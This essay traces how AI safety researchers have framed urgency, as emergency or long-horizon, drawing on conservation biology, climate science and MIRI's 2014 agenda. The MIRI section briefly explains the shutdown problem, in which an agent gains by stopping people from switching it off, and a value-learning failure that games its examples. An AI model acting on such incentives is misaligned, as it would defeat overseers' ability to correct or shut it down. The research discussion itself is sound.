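# Emergency framing and long-horizon framing in the history of AI safety research

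## What it means to call a research problem urgent

The AI safety research community focuses on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including existential risk, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The related AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability and harm from systems already in use, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives welfare benefits. Both communities have had to explain why their problems should receive funding and researchers ahead of other problems.

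AI safety researchers have explained urgency in two main ways. Emergency framing presents a problem as one that people must act on now, because harm is under way or a deadline is close. Long-horizon framing presents a problem as distant but slow to solve, so that basic research should start well before it is needed. *Red Lines*, the Global Call for AI Red Lines published in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, before it became too late to intervene. Ten or twenty years earlier, researchers usually argued that the danger was decades away and that the mathematics would take decades too.

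Calling a research problem urgent may change how people work on it. Conservation biologists have called their field a crisis discipline, one that accepts acting before the evidence is complete because waiting does harm. *The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability* (Patterson, Wyborn and colleagues, 2021) reviews social science research on such language. Campaigners use it to start collective action where there is none, and its other effects are disputed. One risk, according to Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies*, is that quick fixes displace slower, lasting changes. If research works the same way, emergency framing could favour projects that produce results quickly.

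### One word, two demands

Both communities call their work urgent, but they are asking for different things. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) asked "urgently" for government regulation to protect people from AI systems now. That June, the executive committee of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) told policymakers to deploy the tools for a safer future, which it said already existed. In AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, civil society groups at the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 wrote that the need for more research should not hold up "urgent policy priorities that we already have the tools to solve".

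*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that the tools for interpretability did not yet exist and that researchers had to hurry to invent them. Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model. Amodei used "urgent" to mean that research should go faster, while others used it to mean that people should stop waiting for research.

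VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration earlier in 2023, citing a working group that wanted "urgent attention" for both present harms and uncertain hazards on the horizon. A coalition can reasonably sign such a statement, but it doesn't help a funder with one grant to give choose between the two.

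### Soon, slow, bad and certain

Calling a research problem urgent involves at least four questions: how soon the harm would come, how long the research would take, how bad the harm would be, and how sure people are that it will happen.

The urgency of a research problem depends on how soon the harm is expected and how long the research will take. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI of a stated power will arrive. Lead time is how long a line of research needs before anyone can use its results. If the harm is T years away and the lead time is L years, the slack, or how long researchers can wait before starting, is T − L years. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) asked readers to imagine a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. If a defence took 45 years to develop, the slack in 2019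 would be 50 − 45 = 5 years. Since nobody could know the lead time beforehand, Russell expected a worldwide emergency project to start straight away rather than wait until 2068. A problem can therefore be urgent to start on even when the harm is fifty years off.

For a harm already under way, T is zero and the slack is −L, so research that starts now will be late by its full lead time. If a remedy is already available, further study only prolongs the harm. This partly explains why AI ethics groups keep pointing to measures with almost no lead time, such as enforcing existing laws or making companies test their products.

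But a present harm can also need decades of study. Research on discrimination in hiring and in standardised tests, for example, took off after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), scholars realised within a few years that some ideas of fairness are incompatible, because what is fair between groups may not be fair between individuals. Computer scientists were still arguing over definitions half a century later. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) compared the old work with the new and found some identical definitions, along with older insights that later researchers had largely overlooked. The fifty years therefore overstate how hard the problem is, because researchers spent part of that time rediscovering earlier work.

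With advanced AI, nobody knows T or L. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) put his median for transformative AI (roughly, AI able to take over the world if misaligned) at 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. On that forecast, a ten-year research programme begun in 2026 has somewhat better than even odds of finishing in time, so the forecast supports neither "there is time" nor "there is no time". The terms have also changed meaning. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "short timelines" used to mean ten to twenty years, a range that many people with "long" timelines now give.

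A long lead time does not settle when to start, either. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord gave a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early work may address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach. Because most AI risk then seemed 25 to 35 years away, he thought specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or win the subject academic respect. He also gave serial depth as a reason to start early. Some research comes in stages that each depend on the one before, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was less sure of this consideration than of any other on his list, noting that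 examples from business ran to a couple of years at most. Anyone using long-horizon framing therefore needs to argue both that the work is slow and that it will still be useful when the facts change.

Severity is also distinct from urgency, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses the two separately. It judges urgency by the harm already occurring, the speed at which it spreads and the window for intervention, and consequences by their reach, duration and reversibility. It calls for rapid response to highly urgent problems with local effects, and for safeguards before deployment when the effects are wide and irreversible. The scheme is sensible for regulators, but it omits L, so Russell's asteroid, with its fifty-year window, would probably have been assigned to long-term monitoring, the one response his argument rules out.

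People often confuse certainty with distance. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell took this mainly as a claim that the problem is too far off, and answered with the asteroid. But Ng had also asked how anyone could "productively" worry about a planet nobody had set foot on, which questions whether work done now would achieve anything. The asteroid example does not address that doubt, because the asteroid's orbit is known. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records the two objections separately. Two speakers discount the risk because it is distant, and two reject any probability of AI doom as invalid speculation. Five consider other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, more credible.

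Most people don't distinguish between the terms for AI risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of Aidan Gomez, who, in criticising the 2023 summit's focus, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them all with "immediate" risks. The researcher Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger seriously, used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" about as loosely in an article from the same year.

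### "Near-term" and "long-term"

The dispute between the communities is usually described as "near-term" against "long-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) criticised this shorthand, finding that even a single writer might use one criterion for "near" and another for "long". For instance, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy careers defines near-term issues as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. An injustice that today's algorithms make permanent could then be classed as both near-term and long-term, or as neither.

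They proposed that each label names a cluster of issues, and that the clusters conflate four dimensions, each a spectrum. Interpretability is a good test because Amodei's essay describes it in enough detail to place it on all four.

| Dimension | What it asks | Where interpretability falls, on Amodei's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI, or much more advanced AI? | Both: researchers work on existing models, and have found over 30 million concepts in one of them, to prepare for far stronger ones |
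| Impacts | Effects now, or far into the future? | Mostly the next few years, with some now: the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions |
| Certainty | Well understood, or speculative? | Mixed: nobody doubts that models are opaque, but the case that they will deceive people or seek power rested in 2025 largely on theory |
| Extremity | Harm of any size, or only the largest? | Anything from an unexplained mortgage refusal to AI that seeks power for itself |

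The project fits neither cluster. A bigger problem for the scheme is that the table omits Amodei's reason for calling the project urgent. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Interpretability could therefore be ready three to nine years too late. Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss doubts about whether anyone can usefully work on advanced AI today, but they treat these doubts as a belief behind people's priorities and don't include lead time as a separate dimension.

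Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example of why this matters is a dispute that began in 2016, when Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, attacked Nick Bostrom's case for existential risk. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. Etzioni had rebutted an emergency framing, whereas Bostrom's was long-horizon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and how tractable the problem was to work on at that time.

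They also feared that two fixed camps would neglect the problems between them, especially the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, where they placed their own research. They did not count papers, so the neglect is only their judgement. Better labels would not end every dispute, because someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will choose fairness research regardless of its position on the other scales.

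### Who gets to be an expert

The definition of a field influences what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom governments ask for advice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from this point and compare three definitions. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception covers only, or mainly, work on catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception covers work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the Safety Conception and say that researchers often profess it while behaving as if the Catastrophic Conception were true.

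Under the Catastrophic Conception, a specialist in algorithmic bias has no particular standing in a discussion of AI safety. People outside the field noticed this, and the groups behind the 2023 summit statement complained that the organisers had invited only a small subset of civil society. They also warned against treating a narrow section of industry as the primary experts. In March 2024, Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) presented a joint letter about the new US AI Safety Institute. The signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla, wanted the new institute to keep a definition of "AI safety" broad enough to cover every kind of algorithmic harm.

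The case for the Safety Conception is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and conclude that it would prevent more harm than a community with an added restriction. That result follows directly from the ranking rule. Real funders cannot observe expected harm prevented. They have to estimate it from timing, speed, severity and certainty, and the two communities disagree about those estimates. The broad definition also excludes some of AI ethics. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers treat it as one of justice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that work on accountability aims mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

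Another of their observations poses a greater problem for tracing the effects of a framing. Two teams could run similar experiments on present-day models, but if only one presented its results as a lesson about future systems, only that team's work would count as AI safety under the Catastrophic Conception. The framing would then have changed how the work was classified without changing the research itself.

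### How to tell whether a framing changed anything

A scientist may pick a problem because it is urgent, or pick it for some other reason and call it urgent in the grant application. Research agendas, in which groups list the problems they think people should work on and why, record the stated reasons. Stating a reason takes little effort, so it is stronger evidence when a funder gives the same reason and then pays for work it was not paying for before. Even then, urgency has to explain the timing of the change better than the alternatives do. The main alternative is progress in machine learning, which would have opened up some problems and closed others whatever anyone wrote about deadlines.

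Amodei's essay shows how hard the last test is to pass. He stated a reason, and Anthropic committed resources. It was "doubling down" on interpretability, investing in start-ups, and aiming for methods that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But the research had begun long before the essay. Chris Olah and others had been studying the inner workings of image-recognition models since the mid-2010s, and Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company from the start. The sparse autoencoder, a technique borrowed from signal processing, had recently got researchers past a long-standing obstacle. Amodei also hoped interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage. The urgency of April 2025 can explain at most some of the extra effort after that date, and a method that had just begun to work would have attracted people anyway.

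## What happened in other sciences founded on a crisis

Conservation biologists have worked under an emergency framing for forty years, long enough for other researchers to count what they chose to study. The framing came from a short founding essay, *What Is Conservation Biology?*, in which the American biologist Michael Soulé (1985) called the new field a crisis discipline. He compared its relation to ecology with that of surgery to physiology, or war to political science. He wrote that conservation biologists, like surgeons, would need intuition as well as information, because governments often had to decide quickly.

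Soulé's best example came from Western New Guinea, where loggers and settlers were moving in so fast that the Indonesian government decided to set up national parks. No biologist had ever visited two of the largest proposed areas. Advisers recommended them anyway because the areas probably held species found nowhere else, and later expeditions confirmed the guess. The government fixed the boundaries in 1981, and by 1985 development had ruled out all but minor changes. Waiting for a survey would probably have meant losing the parks. But a bad guess would have been just as hard to correct, and Soulé did not give an example of one.

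### What the crisis label allowed

Soulé also compared conservation biology to cancer biology to explain its structure. Cancer researchers borrow from many fields and don't separate basic from applied work very strictly. They share the goal that people should not die of cancer, which no experiment could establish. Soulé listed the equivalent goals for his own field: the diversity of organisms, ecological complexity and evolution are good, and living diversity has value whether or not it is useful to anyone. He conceded that nobody could test or prove these statements. He also listed four working assumptions about nature, including that small populations die out by chance, with the risk rising steeply somewhere below 10 to 30 individuals.

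The label also made it respectable to choose what to save. Soulé thought that a large population with unusual genes was worth more than a small, genetically poor one of the same species, and he told biologists not to mistake the rescue of injured animals for conservation. That comes close to triage, the medical practice of treating first the patients whom treatment will help most. Later researchers turned the choice into a calculation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016) describes. Planners list the available places, the species or habitats they want to protect, and a target for each. They then find either the smallest set of places that meets every target or, if they can protect only a fixed number of places, the set that meets as many targets as possible. In the second case, some species may miss out, but the planners know which ones.

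Conservation biology still took a long view. Soulé said that conservation biologists were distinguished by their concern for the long-term survival of whole systems, including the systems' capacity to keep evolving. One of the essay's two figures shows how large a captive population must be to keep 90% of its original genetic variation for 200 years. The founding text of the best-known crisis discipline thus combined an emergency framing, in which the loss was already happening, with a remedy that had to last for centuries, a longer horizon than almost any in AI safety.

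### What conservation biologists went on to study

At first the crisis drew theorists into conservation biology. Meffe (1997), in *Conservation Biology and the Preservation of Biodiversity*, an early assessment by a biologist in the field, credited it with getting "pure" researchers, who had refused to work on applied problems, to work on real landscapes. Population geneticists and ecologists brought their models, and one result was population viability analysis, a method for estimating how many individuals a species needs to survive. But Meffe thought the field's emergence had been nearly inevitable, and he did not claim that its advances would not have happened without it.

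He also complained that the field had neglected rivers and oceans, and that after more than a decade as a declared crisis discipline it was "still too academic", which he blamed partly on universities that rewarded safe work. Soulé came to a similar view. Interviewed at a conference in Oakland for KQED's *The dean of conservation biology has a message for young scientists*, he worried that the work he had started was getting bogged down in the lab, and he told researchers to go outside. This suggests that emergency framing does not by itself push researchers towards quick practical results.

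The best measurements come from Hintzen, Papadopoulou and colleagues, in *Relationship between conservation biology and ecology shown through machine reading*. They collected the full text of 32,104 articles published between 2000 and 2014 in 16 ecology and conservation biology journals. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together, to sort the vocabulary into 50 topics. They then identified the topics typical of each field and tracked them over time.

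Conservation biology moved a long way towards the study of people, society and policy, while ecology changed little. The number of conservation articles with some typically ecological content rose until 2005, then fell, and by 2014 was back to about its level of a decade earlier, although the field had grown. If ecology had kept its earlier share, the conservation journals would have carried about 1,200 more such articles. The range of topics in conservation biology also narrowed, and did so faster than in ecology.

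The decline is hard to attribute to the crisis framing, because the label dates from 1985 and the decline from 2005. Hintzen and colleagues suspect that researchers noticed how much conservation depends on politics and money, and that they were disappointed with theory. Biologists had often used the species–area relationship, the rule that larger areas hold more species, to predict extinctions when habitat shrank, but it predicted them poorly. By that rule, the near-total clearing of Puerto Rico's forests should have left one or two species of forest bird. Almost all the species survived, because many found shelter in coffee plantations and the forest grew back in time.

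A crisis discipline gives people a reason to drop theory that doesn't help. That may be the framing's main contribution, because it set the standard by which ecology was judged inadequate twenty years later. The data can't confirm this, since they begin fifteen years after Soulé's essay and don't show what came before it. Authors may also have simply learned to send their theoretical papers to ecology journals. Hintzen and colleagues still consider the decline worrying. They return to Soulé's comparison with cancer, where most of the improvement in survival came from earlier detection, better surgery and less smoking rather than from cell biology. Anyone who had cut cell biology because of that record would have done so just before it produced immunotherapy.

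### A quarrel about who belongs

In *What Is Conservation Science?* (2012), Peter Kareiva, chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, and the ecologist Michelle Marvier proposed revising Soulé's essay. They kept the crisis label and the comparison with medicine, but pointed out that doctors had since learned to rely on systematic reviews of evidence rather than on experience and word of mouth, and that conservationists were only starting to. They also wanted human well-being to be a goal alongside biodiversity, recommended working with corporations, and objected to driving poor people off their land to make parks.

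They also objected to the emergency message. They wrote that conservationists routinely describe damage as irreparable, even though nature often recovers. Their example was Bikini Atoll, the site of a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, which they said now has more coral species than before the explosion. They thought hopeless messages were reducing public support. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who would put the environment ahead of economic growth fell from 61% in 1984 to 36% in 2011. This is weak evidence that gloom reduced support, because the United States was still recovering from a financial crisis in 2011, and people tend to care more about growth at such times.

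In his 2013 editorial, *The "New Conservation"*, Soulé went beyond disagreeing about methods and said that the new movement "does not deserve to be labeled conservation". He also objected that its supporters wrongly portrayed the field as out of touch with ordinary people, when the Society for Conservation Biology had included social scientists from the start. Other critics pointed out that most conservation work already took place on land that people log, graze or farm. In *Shared Conservation Goals But Differing Views*, Kareiva and Marvier (2013) replied that they had mainly been describing how the field had developed, not prescribing what it should become. That reply is hard to reconcile with their essay, which repeatedly uses the words "conservationists must".

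The argument became personal. *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) reported that Soulé, the biologist E. O. Wilson and others had complained about Kareiva to his employer, and that another ecologist had compared him to a prostitute working for industry. Kareiva accused the field of bias. He said that in thirty years of editing journals he had never seen reviewers criticise an article that confirmed predictions of doom, while anything less gloomy "gets hammered". He recalled reviewers savaging a paper that found certain migratory warblers were not declining, because they feared it would weaken the case against clearing tropical forests. In 2012, the field's main journal dismissed its editor after she tried to remove advocacy from research papers.

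Kareiva's charge rests on his own memory, and nobody seems to have counted the reviews. *Science* published a study of 100 local ecological communities that found no systematic loss of diversity, so at least one prominent journal would accept good news. But the bias he describes is plausible. If a field's founding values make a certain outcome a disaster, then by those values a reviewer who accepts a mistaken reassurance does much more harm than one who accepts a mistaken alarm. Tallis and the marine ecologist Jane Lubchenco (2014), in an appeal that more than 200 others signed, asked colleagues to stop arguing about philosophy and test which measures work. They said the fight was already inhibiting funding and halting progress.

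### Uncertainty, privilege and competition

Stirling and Burgman (2021), in *Strengthening conservation science as a crisis discipline*, ask what stops a crisis discipline from responding well to crises. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific knowledge is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that precaution means comparing the pros and cons of every option, including the ones nobody powerful favours, and does not demand zero risk, as critics claim. When nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, a precise number may hide how little anyone knows.

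Stirling and Burgman think two features of academic life get in the way. The first is privilege. Prestigious disciplines, institutions and countries decide which questions count, and researchers do less conservation science in the most biodiverse countries, often without local scientists in charge. The second is competitive individualism, which rewards researchers for their own citation counts and influence over ministers. In one survey of more than 1,300 environmental scientists, 98% agreed that the results of publicly funded research should be public property, but only 36% said they shared their own data. Stirling and Burgman argue that when a decision is urgent and the evidence is thin, a distinguished individual's judgement tends to fill the gap, and that it is usually worse than a diverse group's.

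Stirling and Burgman recommend that all journals and funders adopt double-blind review and open data, that universities stop ranking people by citations and grants, and that conservation scientists take Indigenous knowledge and qualitative research seriously. They do not test any of these remedies. Most of the faults they describe are also common in sciences that never declared a crisis, so the crisis label did not create them, though it could make their consequences worse. Their view is in some tension with that of Kareiva and Marvier, who want more quantitative evidence in conservation. Stirling and Burgman accept evidence but worry about people claiming too much for it. The two pairs would give rather different advice to a government that had to decide where to put a park next month.

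### Climate science and the deadline

Physicists had studied the greenhouse effect for more than a century before large numbers of scientists began calling climate change an emergency. In 2019 more than 11,000 scientists signed *World Scientists' Warning of a Climate Emergency*, by the ecologist William Ripple and colleagues. The same year two conservation scientists, Charlie Gardner and Claire Wordley, argued in *Scientists must act on our own warnings to humanity* that publishing more papers was not enough and that scientists should join movements of non-violent civil disobedience.

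In *The tragedy of climate change science* (2021), Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White proposed a moratorium on climate change research. They argued that scientists had long since shown that the problem was real and serious, that governments had not acted, and that further reports gave everyone an excuse to keep waiting. In this case an emergency framing led researchers to ask for less research, so funders can't assume that researchers who declare an emergency are asking for money.

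The main objection to the emergency language concerned deadlines. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners and journalists turned this into "twelve years to save the planet". In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama, Mike Hulme and other colleagues argued that the harm from warming increases gradually and that the science does not make 2030 a point of sudden change. They warned that a missed deadline would leave people either cynical, because the predicted catastrophe had not happened, or resigned, because the deadline implied it was too late. It could also help to justify drastic measures such as solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight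 away from the Earth). They wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline.

Hulme's own essay, *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019), objected more broadly to treating climate change as an emergency. An emergency is supposed to be short, and to justify suspending ordinary politics until it ends. Climate change will last for generations, so governments that treat it as an emergency may neglect other things people value and shut down arguments they need to have.

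These are predictions, and the evidence for them is thin. The 2030 deadline has not arrived, but earlier ones have passed. In 2009 the then Prince Charles said the world had 100 months left to act. That period ended in 2017, and public concern did not obviously collapse. Large school strikes followed two years later. Deadlines may do less damage than Asayama and colleagues feared, perhaps because most people forget them. Their point about the cliff edge is stronger because it doesn't depend on how people react. Choosing a target year means choosing how much harm to accept, and calling that year a deadline hides the choice.

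### What it costs to change subject

If an emergency is real, scientists from other fields will want to help. *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is the largest study of what happens when they do. It covers about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and more than a million US patents, and measures how far each one was from its authors' earlier work.

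For papers, the measure uses the journals in the reference list. Let *a* be the list of how often a new paper cites each journal, and *b* the same list for the author's recent papers. The size of the pivot is the cosine distance between the two lists, 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). A researcher who cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one who cites none of the journals cited in the recent papers scores 1. Hill and colleagues then checked whether the new paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

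The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the worse their papers did. In recent data, about 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots reached the top 5%, against about 2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field, among junior and senior researchers, and with or without funding. It had grown over five decades.

Researchers who change subject may be the ones whose earlier work was going badly, which would produce the same pattern. So Hill and colleagues looked at events that researchers did not choose. When a journal retracted a paper, researchers who had been building on it had to change subject, and their new work did worse too. COVID-19 instead drew scientists from almost every field into one subject. Papers on COVID-19 received unusually many citations, but those by scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier research did worse than those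 by scientists who had been working on related subjects.

Citations aren't the same as usefulness, however, and a less influential paper on an urgent problem may be worth more than a famous one on a trivial subject. If citations did track value, a drop from 7% to 2% would mean that a move was worthwhile only if the new subject was more than three times as important. Some emergencies would easily meet that threshold. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought that the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention and suggested that slow rewards or changing journal tastes might explain part of the effect.

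The pivot penalty should fall as a field trains its own people. The founders of conservation biology all came from other fields, but by 1997, as Meffe noted, universities were offering courses and degrees in it, so new graduates did not have to switch from another field. An emergency that lasts thirty years leaves time for this training, but one that is supposed to end in three does not.

### What to expect when a field declares an emergency

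These cases suggest four things to look for in AI safety, or in any other field that declares an emergency.

1. The first wave of newcomers will produce a lot of work that has less influence than the work of people who were already close to the subject. The gap should be widest for those who travelled furthest, and shrink once universities or training programmes produce specialists.
2. Founding theory will lose ground to work that promises practical results, but slowly, and mostly after the theory has disappointed people. In conservation biology the measured decline began twenty years after the declaration. A much faster drop would suggest some other cause, such as a shorter timeline or a new technique.
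3. Disagreements about how bad things are will turn into disagreements about who belongs in the field, and researchers with reassuring results will complain of hostile reviewers.
4. Some people will attach a date to the emergency. Others will then use the date to argue for drastic measures, or for an end to research and the start of action.

The comparison with conservation biology is weakest on evidence. Soulé could point to hundreds of vertebrate extinctions over the last few centuries, few if any of them natural, and when his colleagues guessed that an unexplored forest held rare animals, someone could go and look. Ecologists learned that the species–area curves were wrong in the same way, by finding that the birds of Puerto Rico were still there. Researchers who study discrimination by deployed software have similar evidence, since they can count the people it turned down. There are no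 extinctions caused by AI to count, so a bad theory of how one might happen could last much longer than a bad theory about birds, and a good theory would be just as hard to confirm.

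## 2000 to 2016: starting early on a distant problem

In 2000 a small group of enthusiasts founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which became the first organisation devoted to the dangers of AI smarter than people. Most computer scientists paid little attention. In 2008 and 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence considered whether machines might improve themselves at an accelerating pace (an "intelligence explosion"). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) reports that the panel was sceptical overall, though its members wanted more research on how complex systems behave. Anyone who wanted to work on the problem therefore had to explain why it needed research now, when most experts thought the danger was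 remote or didn't believe in it at all.

### MIRI's problems

MIRI set out its answer in a technical agenda in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their mistakes. They looked for problems that were concrete enough for immediate progress, that few others were studying, that mattered for making AI safe and not just clever, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. They left out program verification, the technique of proving that software meets its specification, because plenty of people already studied it. Six topics remained:

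- Realistic world-models: how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself. Existing theory treated the agent and its environment as separate.
- Decision theory: how an agent should work out what would happen if it took each of the actions open to it.
- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what one already knows but take too long to work out, such as where a ball will leave a complicated machine whose every part is visible.
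- Vingean reflection: how an agent can trust a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's gets in the way. A consistent and sufficiently powerful system of logic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't vouch for a successor that reasons in the same way.
- Corrigibility: how to build an agent that doesn't resist correction or shutdown.
- Value learning: how an agent can learn what people want from examples. After seeing many happy humans labelled "good", an agent might start building simple puppets that imitate happiness.

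People now call this kind of work agent foundations: mathematical research on idealised reasoning agents, meant to come before anyone builds advanced AI.

Decision theory best shows why Soares and Fallenstein thought someone had to start early. They consider two copies of one program playing the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. Standard causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed, because neither program can physically affect the other. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, defecting gives an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* points and cooperating gives 2*p*, so defecting is always better by one point. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 point each. But identical programs must make the same move, so the only possible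 results are 2 points each or 1 point each, and a program that took this into account would cooperate.

An imperfect copy makes the problem harder. If the other program makes the same choice 98% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points, and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. The arithmetic is easy given the 98%, but nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to get that figure. To get it, a program has to work out what a different program would do if the first program made a move that, being deterministic, it will never make.

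Soares and Fallenstein thought ordinary causal reasoning was probably good enough to build very powerful AI. Its developers might therefore never need the better theory, and their systems could keep making bad decisions in cases like this one. Much of the argument for starting early depends on this claim, because MIRI could have waited if normal AI research were going to solve these problems anyway.

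Soares and Fallenstein call a simple version of corrigibility the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being switched off at 0. It gains by stopping anyone from pressing the off button. If its designers raise the value of being switched off to 20, it gains by pressing the button itself. Setting both values at 10 removes both incentives, which is roughly the idea behind utility indifference. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working, and Soares and Fallenstein regarded the proposal as only a partial solution.

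### "Why Start Now?"

In MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein admit that superintelligent systems are "still firmly in the domain of futurism" and that early work may turn out to be irrelevant, but they still want people to begin "as soon as possible". They end with a "call to arms", a phrase borrowed from the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who had warned in 1994 that society would reject autonomous software unless someone could make it safe. MIRI feared instead that society would fail to reject unsafe software.

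Soares and Fallenstein give a long-horizon reason for their demand for early work, though the demand itself sounds like an emergency framing. They give no date for advanced AI and no estimate of how long their research would take, so nobody could calculate from the agenda how much time there was to spare. They expected the research to help whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. They argue that starting too early wastes some work, while failing to prepare could be disastrous.

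That comparison alone would justify early research on almost any sufficiently terrible possibility. The case for this research also depends on the claim that it will still be useful when the time comes. Ord had questioned such claims five months earlier with his point about nearsightedness. MIRI responded by picking problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, however people built it. Soares and Fallenstein compared their task to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect player that searches a tree of every possible continuation. No computer could search the whole tree, but Shannon's description made clear what a practical program had to approximate.

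The analogy is a little generous to the project. Shannon knew all the rules of chess and had seen working computers, whereas MIRI wanted an equivalent of his paper for general intelligence, where no one could write down the rules. Soares and Fallenstein also conceded that some of their topics sounded more like general AI theory than safety research, and that progress on them might make powerful AI easier to build.

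MIRI later toned down the agenda's wording. The original text, which MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* quotes, called a solid theoretical understanding of why a system is safe "necessary", whereas the revised text calls a formal understanding "important".

### A letter that almost anyone could sign

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter argued that because AI was progressing steadily and would affect society more and more, research on making it robust and beneficial was "both important and timely". It contains no forecast and does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

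More than 8,000 people had signed when the institute listed the prominent names, and the total later passed 11,000. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who pioneered deep learning (the training of large neural networks), as well as the founders of the AI company DeepMind and several MIRI researchers. Etzioni also signed, a year before he argued against Bostrom's case for existential risk.

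It was hard to tell what such a varied group had agreed to. In its 2015 report *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator GiveWell was unsure whether the signatories thought losing control of AI was a problem worth researching. If they did, GiveWell wrote, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern because the people best placed to examine the danger might not be doing so. This reasoning doesn't work, because if both answers count in favour of worrying, learning that the letter had signatures should not have changed anyone's mind.

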